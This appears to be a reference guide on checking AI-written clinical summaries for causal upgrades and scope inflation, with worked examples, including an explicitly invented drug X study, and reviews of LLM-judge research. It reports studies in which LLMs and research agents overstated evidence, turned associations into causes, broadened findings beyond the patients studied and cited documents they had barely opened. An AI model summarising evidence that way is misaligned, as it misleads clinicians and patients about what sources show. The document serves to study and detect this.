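### Why the low counts don't settle the matter for cohort studies

The errors this reference is mainly about, counted in the last two rows, may look rare only because the sources were guidelines, which mostly tell clinicians what to do. A model can't upgrade an association to a causal claim if its source never reports an association. The study doesn't report how many of the quotes contained one, so the counts can't be converted into error rates. Claude Opus 5's five causal upgrades would be alarming if it had quoted 10 associations but trivial if it had quoted 500.

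Guideline authors have also interpreted the studies. If they wrote "reduces" where a cohort study had found only an association, the quoted passage would fully support an AI summary that repeated the word.

The rules for counting also keep the numbers low. The judge could record a causal upgrade only if the quote contained a word of association, and scope inflation only if the quote named the narrower group. Suppose an AI tool writes "Drug X cuts heart attacks by a third" and quotes the invented cohort study from earlier: "Heart attacks occurred in 4% of users and 6% of non-users." The quote has no word such as "associated", so a strict judge would classify "cuts" as an unsupported addition rather than a causal upgrade. The judge would not record scope inflation because the quote doesn't mention women aged 50 to 65 with type 2 diabetes. A longer quote that included the design and the participants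 would expose both errors.

The judge also didn't penalise a claim for omitting a condition that was already in the question. This is fair when a clinician asks about one patient with diabetes. But if someone then copies the answer into a leaflet or a guideline, the claim may appear there without its restriction to patients with diabetes. When a claim contained two kinds of exaggeration, the judge recorded only one, giving priority to causal upgrade, then scope inflation, then strength inflation.

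The prompt for summarizing a cohort study should ask for three passages: one stating the result, one explaining how patients came to receive the treatment, and one describing the patients.

### How far to trust an LLM judge

Checking every claim by hand is slow, so all these studies used software as the judge. Zhang and colleagues tested theirs against two human annotators, both authors of the paper, who labelled 70 pairs of claims and quotes without seeing the software's verdicts. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.853 between the two annotators, and 0.858 and 0.810 between each annotator and the software.

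Both annotators agreed with all 30 of the judge's "fully supported" verdicts. Whenever they disagreed with the judge, they rated the claim as better supported, so the published support rates may be slightly too low. But they checked only the level of support in the 70 pairs. The researchers don't report any human check of the four kinds of shortfall, so the counts of causal upgrade and scope inflation are less certain than the overall rates.

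Two other LLM judges evaluated the same answers. With Grok 4.3 as judge, the share of quoted claims with full support fell from 77% to 64% for GPT-5.4 and from 38% to 30% for Claude Opus 5. The ranking of the two models did not change. The number of scope inflations varied more between judges. For Gemini 3.6 Flash, it was 12 with two of the judges and 25 with GPT-5 mini.

Wang and colleagues got less encouraging results when they compared several LLM judges with medical doctors. The doctors' kappa with each other was 0.83 on whether a statement had full support, while GPT-4o's kappa with the doctors was 0.41. Two small models built for medical inference scored only 0.18 and 0.26, so models built for medicine do not necessarily judge well. These were older models, and the doctors themselves agreed less (0.66) on whether a single citation helped to support a statement.

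Jin and colleagues found that large models, including GPT-5, averaged 72–74% accuracy on five sets of medical claims that people had already labelled. Some of the apparent errors were faults in the test. When annotators reviewed 200 answers marked wrong from Med-V1, the team's own small model, they judged 139 to be acceptable answers or responses to badly written claims.

The same team used Med-V1 to check about 57,000 statements in published clinical guidelines against the papers they cited. It flagged about 5% as contradicting their source. Annotators reviewed 100 of these and confirmed 32. One was a guideline's claim that exercise before knee replacement improved physical function 12 weeks after surgery, when the cited trial had found no lasting benefit over that period. More than half of the confirmed errors concerned how well a treatment works.

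Two-thirds of the flags were not confirmed errors, but finding the other third by hand would have meant reading tens of thousands of citations. It makes sense to use an LLM judge to decide what a person reads first. The person should also read a sample of the claims the judge passed, because some may contain errors it missed.

### Supported claims that are wrong

A claim can pass all four tests and still be bad advice because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, the source may be out of date. One of their four guidelines dates from 2019, so a model could quote it perfectly but give advice that newer evidence has superseded. A claim may also be correct even if the quote supporting it is inadequate.

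Citation scores can fall as answers improve. When Wang and colleagues gave a small LLM relevant papers before it answered, its share of correct yes-or-no answers rose from 71% to 83%, but citation recall dropped from 59% to 49%. They say this happened because the scores measure whether a source supports each statement, even if the statement is irrelevant to the question. Judging a tool therefore requires both its citation score and its accuracy.

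An exact quote can also mislead. Suppose the drug X paper says, "Users had a third fewer heart attacks. The difference disappeared after adjustment for kidney disease." If a tool quoted only the first sentence, the quote would pass the wording check, and a judge that saw only the quote would accept the claim that users had fewer heart attacks. The reader needs to see the sentences around the quote, so a useful tool links to the exact place in the full text.

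*When fluency outpaces provenance* distinguishes whether a source is adequate from whether it exists or supports the claim. To judge adequacy, the reader has to consider the study's design, date and participants. Jin and colleagues say their model doesn't assess study design, risk of bias or how widely a result applies.

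## Catching causal claims that a study cannot support

An exact quote from a paper may not be enough to show that a claim such as "Drug X cuts heart attacks" presents an association as cause and effect. A reader also has to compare the summary's wording with the paper's, and then check both against what the researchers did.

### Comparing the verb with the study design

1. Read the methods section to find out who decided which patients got the treatment. If patients and their doctors decided, the study is observational, even if the title includes words such as "controlled", "prospective" or "matched".
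2. In the summary, mark the words that link the treatment to the outcome, such as "cuts", and any qualifier, such as "may". The link can also be a noun, as in "the benefit of drug X".
3. Find the sentence in the source that reports the same result, and mark its linking words too.
4. Decide whether the design and analysis support the summary's wording. In a trial, check that the result compares the groups as the researchers assigned them. In an observational study, check which differences between the groups the researchers adjusted for, and what they had to assume.

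The third step isn't enough by itself, because the source may also overstate its result. *Causal Language in Observational Studies* (2025) used a small language model to classify 81,132 conclusions from the abstracts of observational studies. Of these, 31.0% contained a causal claim, though some of those claims may be justified.

A mismatch in causal language between a summary and its source isn't always an error. *Causal language jumps and non-alignments between clinical practice guidelines and original studies* (Wang, Wei and Labrecque, 2026) compared statements in diabetes guidelines with the studies they cited. Of 114 causal statements, 31 (27.2%) made a stronger causal claim than any of their references. But only 15 of the 191 cited studies were observational. One guideline, for example, credited a trial with increasing the number of people who quit smoking, while the trial report stated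 only that the programme "was associated with" quitting. The trial had randomised groups of patients, so the guideline's stronger wording was reasonable. Wang and colleagues could not tell how many of the 31 mismatches were justified.

### A scale of causal wording

*Causal and Associational Language in Observational Health Research* (Haber, Wieten and colleagues, 2022) collected the linking words from 1,170 non-randomised studies in 18 leading journals. Forty-seven reviewers rated how strongly each word implies a cause: none, weak, moderate or strong. The table broadly follows their ranking but adds a middle row for causal verbs with a qualifier.

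| Wording | What it implies | When to use it |
|---|---|---|
| "was correlated with", "was associated with" | The two things occurred together | Any sound comparison |
| "was linked to", "predicted" | One thing helps to forecast the other | Any sound comparison in which the treatment came first |
| "may reduce", "appears to lower" | The treatment is a possible cause | An observational study with good reasons to suspect an effect, or a trial with an imprecise result |
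| "lowered", "reduced", "led to" | The treatment is the cause | A sound randomised trial, or an observational study that defends its causal assumptions |
| "prevents", "causes" | The treatment is the cause, with no doubt expressed | Strong, consistent evidence, usually from several studies |

"Cuts" makes a causal claim, as "reduced" does. So does "prevents", which can also suggest that nobody who takes the drug has a heart attack, although 4% of the users of drug X had one.

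Grammar can imply causation, just as vocabulary can. Haber and colleagues point out that "people with X had lower Y" can be a plain description, while "X lowered Y" presents X as the cause. A summary writer can often correct an unsupported causal claim by making the patients the subject of the sentence instead of the drug, as in "women who took drug X had fewer heart attacks".

The scale is only a rough guide, because readers disagree about these words. The reviewers came close to a consensus only on "cause". More than half (26 of 47) thought that even "associate" carried some causal implication. When two reviewers independently rated whole sentences, they agreed only 35% of the time. A checker should therefore spend little time on differences between neighbouring rows and concentrate on summaries that move a claim from the first three rows to the last two.

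### Correcting the drug X summary

In the invented study of drug X, either kidney disease or frailty could explain the whole difference in heart attacks. Suppose doctors hesitate to prescribe the drug to frail women, so that 4,000 of the 5,000 users are robust and 1,000 are frail, while 2,000 of the non-users are robust and 3,000 are frail. Suppose also that 3% of robust women and 8% of frail women have a heart attack within five years, whether or not they take the drug.

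| | Heart attacks among users | Heart attacks among non-users | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust women | 120 of 4,000 (3%) | 60 of 2,000 (3%) | 1.0 |
| Frail women | 80 of 1,000 (8%) | 240 of 3,000 (8%) | 1.0 |
| All women | 200 of 5,000 (4%) | 300 of 5,000 (6%) | 0.67 |

The risk ratio is the users' risk divided by the non-users' risk. The crude ratio, which ignores frailty, is 4% ÷ 6% = 0.67. Within each row of similar women, the ratio is 1.0, meaning no difference in risk. The crude ratio is lower only because 80% of the users are robust, compared with 40% of the non-users.

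Researchers can adjust for frailty by calculating what each group's risk would be if both had the same mix of robust and frail women. The whole study has 6,000 robust women and 4,000 frail ones. At the users' risks, 180 of the robust women and 320 of the frail women would have heart attacks, for a total of 500, or 5%. Non-users have the same risks as users at each level of frailty, so their adjusted risk is also 5%, and the adjusted ratio is 1.0.

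This works perfectly only because the example assumes perfect records. If the records identified only half of the frail women in each group, the women recorded as robust would include 500 frail users and 1,500 frail non-users.

- Among users recorded as robust, 160 of 4,500 (3.6%) have a heart attack.
- Among non-users recorded as robust, 180 of 3,500 (5.1%) do.
- Among women recorded as frail, the risk is still 8% in both groups.

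The same adjustment now gives 4.4% for users and 5.7% for non-users, a ratio of 0.78. The paper could truthfully report a 22% lower risk "after adjustment for frailty", even though the drug has no effect. The word "adjusted" alone therefore does not justify changing "was associated with" to "reduced".

If the paper reports only the totals and the number of frail women in each group, an accurate summary would be: "In a cohort study of women aged 50 to 65 with type 2 diabetes, 4% of those who took drug X had a heart attack within five years, compared with 6% of those who did not. Those who took it were less frail, which could explain the difference." If the paper also gives the results in the table, the second sentence should be: "Among women of similar frailty, there was no difference."

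### The dispute over causal wording

Some journals try to prevent unsupported causal claims by restricting authors' wording. AMA Style Insider's *The Use of Cause-and-Effect Language in the JAMA Network Journals* explains that JAMA and its sister journals allow cause-and-effect language only for randomised trials and controlled laboratory experiments. Researchers reporting other studies can argue in the discussion section that an association might be causal, but they can't present the finding as causal. According to *Covariate selection strategies and estimands*, the *New England Journal of Medicine* also bars causal language from observational studies.

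Miguel Hernán, an epidemiologist at Harvard, and others argue that many observational studies ask causal questions and should say so. For example, researchers who adjust for frailty are usually trying to isolate a drug's effect. Of the 390 papers that Haber and colleagues read in full, 80% discussed how the exposure and outcome might be causally related, but under 4% set out a formal causal model. Authors who avoid the word "cause" can suggest an effect without having to defend it.

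In *Causal Inference About the Effects of Interventions From Observational Studies*, Dahabreh and Bibbins-Domingo (2024) prefer well-conducted trials for causal questions. But they argue that good observational studies may support causal interpretations when strong assumptions hold, and may be the only practical source of evidence on some treatments.

Cautious wording may not make readers cautious. *Hedges, mottes, and baileys* describes an experiment in which participants read abstracts of non-experimental research written in either plain causal language or ambiguous statistical language. Participants rated study design and analysis higher when the language was ambiguous. They also thought the ambiguous versions supported policy recommendations at least as well, although the recommendations made sense only if there was a causal effect. The researchers still advise against simply replacing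 "predicts" with "causes", and would prefer that authors start from a clear causal question.

In the editorial *Guiding causal inference research in general medical journals*, Feeney, Islam and Kurth (2026) report that The BMJ now decides case by case whether to allow causal wording. They endorse advice from the epidemiologists Labrecque and Kezios that researchers who ask a causal question should give a causal answer and state the assumptions behind it. Researchers should also distinguish the true effect from their estimate, since the two match only if the assumptions hold.

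The critics of the restrictions have the better argument about how researchers should write, because hiding a causal question makes its assumptions harder to check. But their argument doesn't justify "cuts" in the drug X summary. That word would still need a causal analysis to support it and a statement of what the analysis assumes.

### Target trial emulation

Target trial emulation is one way to make a causal question explicit. Researchers describe the randomised trial they would run if they could, then imitate it as closely as possible with existing records. *Transparent Reporting of Observational Studies Emulating a Target Trial* (Cashin, Hansford and colleagues, 2025) sets out the TARGET statement, a 21-item checklist for reporting such studies.

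For drug X, the researchers would first describe the ideal trial. It might enrol women aged 50 to 65 with type 2 diabetes who had never taken the drug, assign half of them to start it, and count heart attacks over five years. The researchers would then search medical records for women who met the same criteria. They would follow each user from the day she began the drug, and each non-user from a day when she was eligible to begin.

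Starting follow-up at the right time avoids immortal time bias. Suppose the researchers counted every woman who took the drug at any point in the five years as a user from the first day. A woman who began it in year three must have survived the first two years, and the analysis would wrongly count those years as time on the drug. A woman who died of a heart attack before she could begin would count as a non-user, so even a useless drug would appear to save lives.

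Emulation doesn't remove confounding. The researchers still have to assume they have measured and adjusted for every important difference between the groups. In the example with incomplete frailty records, that assumption is false, so even a perfectly timed emulation could produce the misleading ratio of 0.78.

Under the TARGET checklist, authors should state their assumptions and discuss how plausible they are, so a summary writer can look for both. Cashin and colleagues stress that the checklist is a guide to reporting, not a test of quality. They also advise authors not to call their work an "emulated trial", because readers may mistake it for a randomised one. An AI tool could make the same mistake, so the prompt should include an explicit question about whether the researchers assigned the treatment at random.

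Wang, Wei and Labrecque assessed how well 53 trials and observational studies cited in diabetes guidelines reported the elements of a target trial. Most of the studies did not clearly state which causal effect they aimed to estimate. If a paper makes a careful causal argument, the summary can repeat its conclusion and main assumption: "The researchers estimated that drug X reduced heart attacks by 22%, assuming that their records captured frailty accurately."

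### What software can detect

Software can search a summary for causal wording much faster than a person can. For example, the open-source system meta-pipe uses LLMs to carry out most of the steps of a systematic review and write it up, and its final check scans the manuscript for 12 kinds of overclaim (Lin and Yeh, 2026).

| Pattern | Example |
|---|---|
| Causal verb for non-randomised data | "Smoking caused increased mortality", from a cohort study |
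| Claim about people outside the study | "All patients with cancer should", from a study of one type of breast cancer |
| Recommendation with no rating of the evidence | "Clinicians should prescribe" |
| Superlative with no citation | "The most effective treatment" |
| Certain wording for an uncertain result | "This clearly demonstrates", with a wide confidence interval |
| Claim about an outcome nobody measured | A conclusion about safety from data on benefits alone |
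| Firm statement when studies disagree | "Treatment consistently improves", when results vary widely |
| Statistical significance treated as importance | "Highly significant", implying a large effect |
| Lack of evidence treated as evidence of no effect | "No difference in mortality was found", from two small trials |
| Harms played down | A long discussion of benefits and one sentence on safety |
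| Long-term claim from a short study | "Long-term survival benefit", from 12 months of data |
| Superiority over a treatment not compared | "Superior to standard chemotherapy", with no direct comparison |

The first pattern on the list is the causal upgrade, where a summary makes a causal claim that the study cannot support. The list gives human checkers useful prompts, but Lin and Yeh haven't measured the scanner's precision (the share of its flags that are real errors) or its recall (the share of real errors it flags). They also haven't tried it on a real clinical review.

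A filter that checks only the verb and the study design would wrongly flag the statement that smoking causes death. Much of the evidence for that statement comes from observational studies, but together those studies justify the word "causes".

The same filter would miss causation that a sentence only implies. "Doctors should offer drug X to women with type 2 diabetes" has no causal verb, but it is good advice only if the drug works. The third pattern might flag this sentence for lacking an evidence rating, but adding a rating would clear the flag without settling whether the drug works. Of the 400 abstracts in the study by Haber and colleagues that recommended some action, 44.5% implied a stronger causal link in the recommendation than in the sentence reporting the finding. The phrase "risk factor" can also imply causation. *Covariate selection strategies and estimands* found it in 59 of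 66 articles, and some authors discussed risk factors as targets for treatment, which makes sense only if they are causes.

LLMs can in principle recognise implied causes, but the ones researchers have tested did so poorly. Kunle-John, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *PubMedCausal*, had people label 30,000 short passages from medical abstracts by whether they expressed a causal relation. The best small model trained on these labels, PubMedBERT, found 75% of the causal passages, and 73% of its flags were correct. The best LLM working from a prompt alone, Llama 3.3 70B, found 64%, but only 30% of its flags were correct. The annotators found the task hard too, and their agreement before they resolved their differences was only 0.48 (kappa).

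*Benchmarking LLMs for Pairwise Causal Discovery in Biomedical and Multi-Domain Contexts* (Anuyah, Shajee-Mohan and colleagues, 2026) shows why searching for causal words isn't enough. "The cause of the rash is unknown" contains the word "cause" but doesn't identify one. "The patient has an infection. His temperature rose" implies a cause without using the word. The best of the 13 LLMs tested averaged just under 50% across four detection tasks, and it did worst, at 34%, when the cause was implied across more than one sentence. Both benchmarks used open models with at most 70 billion parameters, so the best current models may do much better.

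These benchmarks test whether a model can recognise a causal claim, but a checker must also detect when a claim is stronger than the source's. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) describes models that compare press releases with the abstracts of the papers they publicise. The models did worst on direct causal claims, especially when one text stated a cause directly and the other less directly. Software can therefore easily miss a change from "may reduce" to "reduces".

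*Medical Causal Hypothesis Verification with Large Language Models* (Ahmed, Islam and colleagues, 2026) tested whether eight LLMs could tell if published research supported a causal claim. The models assessed 17 statements, such as "diabetes causes renal disease". Four clinicians had judged 11 of the statements supported and 6 unsupported. The models' accuracy ranged from 0.53 to 0.82.

Answering "yes" every time would have scored 11 out of 17, or 0.65, so that range is weaker than it looks. Five of the eight models got 12 right, just one more. No model rejected more than three of the six unsupported statements, and some rejected only one. The test is very small and includes older models such as GPT-4o, but a tendency to say "yes" is a serious fault in a tool meant to catch causal upgrades.

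It is safer to limit an LLM to quoting, for each claim, the sentence on how patients came to receive the treatment, the source's wording of the result, and any advice that depends on a causal effect. A person can then decide whether the claim is justified. None of these studies tested this arrangement, but it makes the model's work easy to check.

### Trial results softened to associations

Summaries can also understate causal evidence by describing an effect shown in a randomised trial as a mere association. A clinician may then dismiss good evidence, or a guideline panel may rate its certainty too low. All 12 of meta-pipe's patterns are for detecting overclaiming, so the scanner isn't designed to catch this error.

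Randomised trials can support causal claims, but their abstracts often use softer wording. Haber and colleagues examined 105 randomised trials and found that the most common linking word in the abstracts was "associate" (16 trials), just ahead of "reduce" (14). An AI tool that faithfully copied these verbs would therefore understate some trial results. A tool that automatically changed every "reduced" to "was associated with" would understate even more of them, so a filter should flag causal verbs for human review instead of rewriting them.

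If a sound randomised trial of drug X had produced the same figures as the cohort study, the right summary would be: "In women aged 50 to 65 with type 2 diabetes, drug X reduced the five-year risk of a heart attack from 6% to 4%." This causal wording would be right even if the trial report used the phrase "was associated with".

Some results from randomised trials do not support causal wording, though. If the researchers compared women who took all their tablets with women who skipped many, the women's own behaviour determined which group they were in. Women who take every tablet may also be healthier in other ways, so "was associated with" is the right wording for that comparison.

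## Catching findings stretched beyond the people studied

A summary can use the right verb for a finding and still mislead readers about whom the finding applies to. This error, called scope inflation, usually comes from omitted words, so a reader who checks only the words present will miss it. It is safer to list what the source reports about its patients and methods, then look for each item in the summary.

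### Comparing source and summary field by field

1. Write down the four parts of the study's PICO, using the methods section and the table of participants' characteristics, not the abstract.
2. Add the eligibility limits (whom the researchers excluded), the setting (such as the country, and whether patients came from hospitals or general practice) and the length of follow-up.
3. Fill in the same seven fields from the summary, using only its own words. Write "not stated" for anything missing, even if the answer seems obvious.
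4. Mark each field of the summary as the same, broader, narrower, missing or different.
5. For every mismatch, decide whether it would change whom a clinician treats or how much benefit the clinician expects. If so, put the missing words back.

*Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) gives the example of a trial that tested dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, in young people. LLaMA 3.3 70B's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for controlling blood sugar in this group.

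| Field | Conclusion of the abstract | Summary | Does the difference matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | Young people with type 2 diabetes, with or without metformin or basal insulin | Young people with type 2 diabetes | Probably not, because the trial included both groups |
| Intervention | 0.75 or 1.5 mg once a week | Dulaglutide | Not much, because a prescriber will look up the dose |
| Comparator | Placebo | Not stated | Yes, because the drug may be no better than existing ones |
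| Outcome | Better blood sugar control, no effect on body mass index | "Effective and safe" for blood sugar control | Yes, because safety is an addition and the result for body mass index is missing |
| Follow-up | 26 weeks | Not stated | Yes, because patients may take the drug for years |
| Eligibility limits and setting | Not stated | Not stated | Unknown without the full paper |

The last row shows why the comparison needs the full paper, not just the text the model read. In *Faithful by Design*, Williams (2026) had three LLMs summarise 200 trials from ClinicalTrials.gov records. The models received seven fields from each record, including the interventions, the outcomes and the number of participants, but not the eligibility criteria, so they couldn't pass on the exclusions listed there.

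Searching for suspicious wording can't replace this comparison. The scanner in meta-pipe has a pattern for claims about people outside the study, but a pattern can't match a population that the summary leaves out.

### Which omissions matter

Every summary leaves something out, so a checker who flags every gap will soon be ignored. *FactPICO* (Joseph, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used a four-point scale to separate small gaps from serious ones. Two senior medical students rated how well 345 plain-language summaries of trial abstracts conveyed each part of PICO. A part scored 4 if it was accurate, 3 if it was vague or slightly wrong, 2 if it was badly wrong or lacked critical details, and 1 if it was absent.

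One summary described a trial of two injections for knee pain, morphine and a steroid, but didn't mention that the trial combined them with the anaesthetic bupivacaine. The rater noticed the omission and judged it unimportant. Another summary, by GPT-4, had a more serious omission. In the trial, people received either general advice on healthy eating or personalised advice, which for some included the result of a gene test. GPT-4 wrote only that some people learned whether they had the gene, and that this didn't change their diet. It left out the general advice, so readers couldn't tell what the researchers had compared.

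GPT-4 averaged 3.56 for outcomes and 3.52 for interventions, but only 3.12 for populations. The models are old, but populations are probably still hard to judge. The two raters agreed less about the population than about any other part of PICO (a kappa of 0.56, compared with 0.80 for interventions). Automatic scoring methods did worse. The best one had an LLM pick out the key elements of the trial before scoring the summary, and its population scores still correlated only weakly with the raters' (a rank correlation of 0.27).

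As a practical test, a detail left out of the summary matters if it would make a clinician hesitate to treat a patient whom the summary covers but the study did not. For drug X, it would matter if the summary left out that all the women had diabetes, but not if it left out the number of hospitals that took part.

### Drug X in people at lower risk

Suppose now that drug X works, and that a sound randomised trial in women aged 50 to 65 with type 2 diabetes found the same figures as the cohort study. The drug reduces the five-year risk of a heart attack from 6% to 4%. The benefit to a patient depends on the baseline risk, which is the risk without the drug. The number needed to treat is how many people must take the drug for one of them to avoid a heart attack:

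number needed to treat = 1 ÷ (baseline risk × relative reduction)

For the women in the trial, this is 1 ÷ (0.06 × 1/3) = 50. The next table applies the same one-third reduction to two other groups.

| Group | Risk without the drug | Risk with the drug | Heart attacks prevented per 1,000 people | Number needed to treat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher-risk patients | 12% | 8% | 40 | 25 |
| Women in the trial | 6% | 4% | 20 | 50 |
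| Younger people without diabetes | 0.6% | 0.4% | 2 | 500 |

"Cuts heart attacks by a third" describes all three rows, but the decision to prescribe could differ between them. Suppose the drug also causes serious bleeding in 5 of every 1,000 people who take it, whatever their risk of a heart attack. Among 1,000 women like those in the trial, it would prevent 20 heart attacks and cause 5 bleeds, while among 1,000 of the younger people it would prevent 2 heart attacks and still cause 5 bleeds.

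Even the figure of 500 holds only if the relative effect is the same in people without diabetes, whom the trial didn't include. If the drug reduced their risk by a tenth instead of a third, the number needed to treat would be about 1,700. If the drug protects the heart only by correcting something that diabetes causes, people without diabetes would get no benefit. Guideline panels treat this kind of mismatch as indirectness, but they can do so only if the summary describes the participants.

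### How often LLMs broadened findings

Peters and Chin-Yee collected 4,900 summaries from ten LLMs, 4,300 of abstracts and 600 of full articles. Half of the 200 abstracts came from leading medical journals such as *The Lancet*, and half from journals such as *Nature* that cover many sciences. The 100 full articles all reported clinical studies. The researchers classed a text as broad if its conclusions contained any of three signs:

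- a generic, which is an unquantified statement about a whole category, such as "statins reduce heart attacks"
- the present tense, as in "the treatment is effective" instead of "was effective"
- advice, as in "doctors should offer the treatment"

A third researcher, who didn't know where the texts came from, classified 100 of them and mostly agreed (kappa 0.79 to 0.95). The table gives the share of broad texts for the 100 medical abstracts. Some models also received a prompt telling them not to introduce inaccuracies.

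| Source of the text | Plain request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | – |
| Claude 2 | 19% | Not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | Not tested |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | Not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51% | Not tested |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
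| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Summaries from six of the ten models were significantly more likely than the original papers to contain a broad conclusion. The exceptions were GPT-3.5 Turbo and the three Claude models. The two groups are not sharply separated, since ChatGPT-4.5 was among the six with 41% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was among the exceptions with 40%. The most common change was from a quantified statement to a generic one.

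Asking for accuracy nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion across the models (odds ratio 1.90, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26), although Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved. Peters and Chin-Yee speculate that mentioning inaccuracies made them more likely, much as people told not to think of something tend to think of it, but they didn't test this. Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* offers a possible reason that models broaden findings in general: the people whose ratings help to train them may prefer answers that sound helpful and widely applicable.

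Lowering the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, did help. At temperature 0, the odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower than at 0.7. Many chat interfaces don't let users change this setting, so the finding is mainly useful to developers and review teams that run models through their own software.

The researchers also compared LLM summaries of the full articles with summaries that experts had written for clinicians in *NEJM Journal Watch*. The expert summaries were not significantly broader than the articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the LLM summaries as in the expert ones (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). The paper describes this as "nearly five times more likely", but an odds ratio overstates the difference in likelihood when the outcome is common. If 30% of the expert summaries were broad, for example, an odds ratio of 4.85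 would mean that 68% of the LLM summaries were, a little over twice as many. The comparison included only GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, so it doesn't show how Claude compares with expert writers.

### What the three signs don't measure

The three signs are grammatical, and none directly shows whether a summary dropped the population or presented an association as a cause. One original abstract reported that, among adults with obesity, bariatric (weight-loss) surgery "was associated" with fewer obesity-related cancers than no surgery. DeepSeek's summary kept the population, the comparison and the word "associated", but changed "was" to "is". That counted as broadening, though few clinicians would treat anyone differently because of it.

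Another abstract reported that, among women who had had diabetes in pregnancy, each additional healthy factor "was associated with" a lower risk of type 2 diabetes. ChatGPT-4o wrote that every additional healthy choice "significantly lowers the risk". This turns an association into a cause, but the researchers list it only as a change of tense. If the model had written "lowered", the summary would have made the same causal claim with no change of tense.

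The sentence "Drug X cut heart attacks by a third" would pass as a restricted conclusion because it is in the past tense and gives no advice, even though it omits the population and asserts a cause. The percentages in the table therefore don't measure the kind of scope inflation that matters to a prescriber, and the true rates could be higher or lower. The researchers also didn't judge whether the broader statements were justified, although Utrecht University's announcement calls them "inaccurate conclusions".

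### Tests of newer models

Newer models have replaced all ten of these, so the ranking is no guide to which tool to use today. The best recent evidence is from *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026), which tested seven systems that search for documents and write long reports with citations. For each main conclusion in a report, one LLM agent looked through the cited documents for support, and another looked for limits and contradictions. An LLM judge then scored the conclusion from 1 (faithful) to 5 (fundamentally misleading), where 3 or more meant it was materially stronger or broader than the evidence.

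On the largest set of questions, the share of conclusions that scored 3 or more was 27% for GPT 5.6 Sol, 29% for GPT 5.6 Luna, 52% for Claude Opus 5.5, 60% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research. One recurring pattern was "scope expansion", in which a result from a particular set-up became a general rule. The 2025 advice to prefer Claude doesn't hold on this test, where both Claude models did worse than both GPT models.

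These rates may be too high. A human annotator scored a sample of the same conclusions and gave a 3 or more to only 62% of those the judge had scored 3 or more. The judge also combined strength and scope in one score, and the published examples come mostly from computing, not medicine.

The researchers then tested ways to reduce the problem in Luna and Sonnet 5. Both models had written mostly from short search extracts. Luna had opened only 19% of the documents it cited, and Sonnet 5 only 2%. Giving them the full documents helped a little, as did instructing them to match their claims to the evidence. Doing both cut the share of materially overstated conclusions from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5.

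This looks like the opposite of the 2025 result, in which asking for accuracy made summaries broader. The models, prompts and measures all differ, so it is unclear which accounts for the change. For a clinical summary, it makes sense to give the model the full paper, ask it to limit each claim to the patients studied, and check whether it did.

According to *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made no distortions in 75 answers to questions about cancer research papers, though they did omit information. It may therefore be safer to give a model the narrower task of filling in the source's side of the PICO table, with a quote for each field, than to ask it whether a summary is too broad. A person should look up any field the model leaves blank.

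Two other results are more reassuring but are weaker evidence. Zhang and colleagues counted only 3 to 12 scope inflations per model in answers drawn from guidelines, but their counting rules kept the numbers low. In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch informally tried the three 2025 prompts on a single article, Peters and Chin-Yee's own, using ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The same kinds of broadening didn't reliably appear. None of these tests repeats the 2025 study on clinical papers with current models.

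### How readers interpret generics

Whether changing "reduced" to "reduces" does harm depends partly on how readers interpret it. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, showed 18 one-sentence findings from psychology and medicine to 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate or professional degrees. They also did 50 runs each with ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. Each finding appeared as a generic ("statins reduce the risk"), in the past tense, or with a hedge such as "might" or "the study suggests". Participants used five-point scales to rate how widely each finding applied and how credible it was.

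Overall, participants rated generics about a third of a point more widely applicable than the past-tense versions, but found the past-tense versions very slightly more credible. A cautious writer therefore needn't worry that the past tense will make a finding less convincing.

Biomedical researchers rated the same generic statements as applying less widely than laypeople did, by about half a point. ChatGPT-5's ratings were a quarter of a point higher than the laypeople's, and DeepSeek's were half a point higher. A researcher may therefore write "statins reduce the risk" with unstated limits in mind, while a patient or an LLM interprets the sentence as applying to nearly everyone.

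When the researchers asked how best to report a finding from a single study, 64% of the human participants chose "this study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment", and only 6% chose the plain generic. ChatGPT-5 chose the generic in 52% of its runs, often citing its clarity and directness. DeepSeek's choices were closer to the human participants' choices. These preferences might help explain why LLM summaries contain so many generics, but rating single sentences is a different task from summarising a paper.

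The study also casts doubt on the popular remedy of making models report results in the past tense, which Peters and Chin-Yee suggested to developers in 2025. Laypeople thought that past-tense findings applied almost as widely as generics, whereas psychologists and biomedical researchers made a sharper distinction. Some participants also pointed out that "was effective" could mean that a treatment no longer works. Changing the tense is therefore a poor substitute for stating which patients were studied, although the researchers didn't test whether stating this works better. Participants read all the sentences without context, and most came from Western countries.

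### When a broader statement is reasonable

Grawitch argues that a broader statement in a summary isn't always a mistake. On this view, abstracts are deliberately cautious, while discussion sections interpret the results and explain why they matter. A summary falls somewhere between the two, and readers expect some interpretation from it. Comparing a summary with an abstract can show that the summary makes a broader claim, but not whether that claim is justified.

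Peters and Chin-Yee accept part of this. They write that evidence can justify generics, and that the public reasonably wants to know what a result means for them now. But they reply that the standard for a summary is fidelity to the text. If a user asks only for a summary of a paper, a conclusion broader than the paper's is a fault even if it is true.

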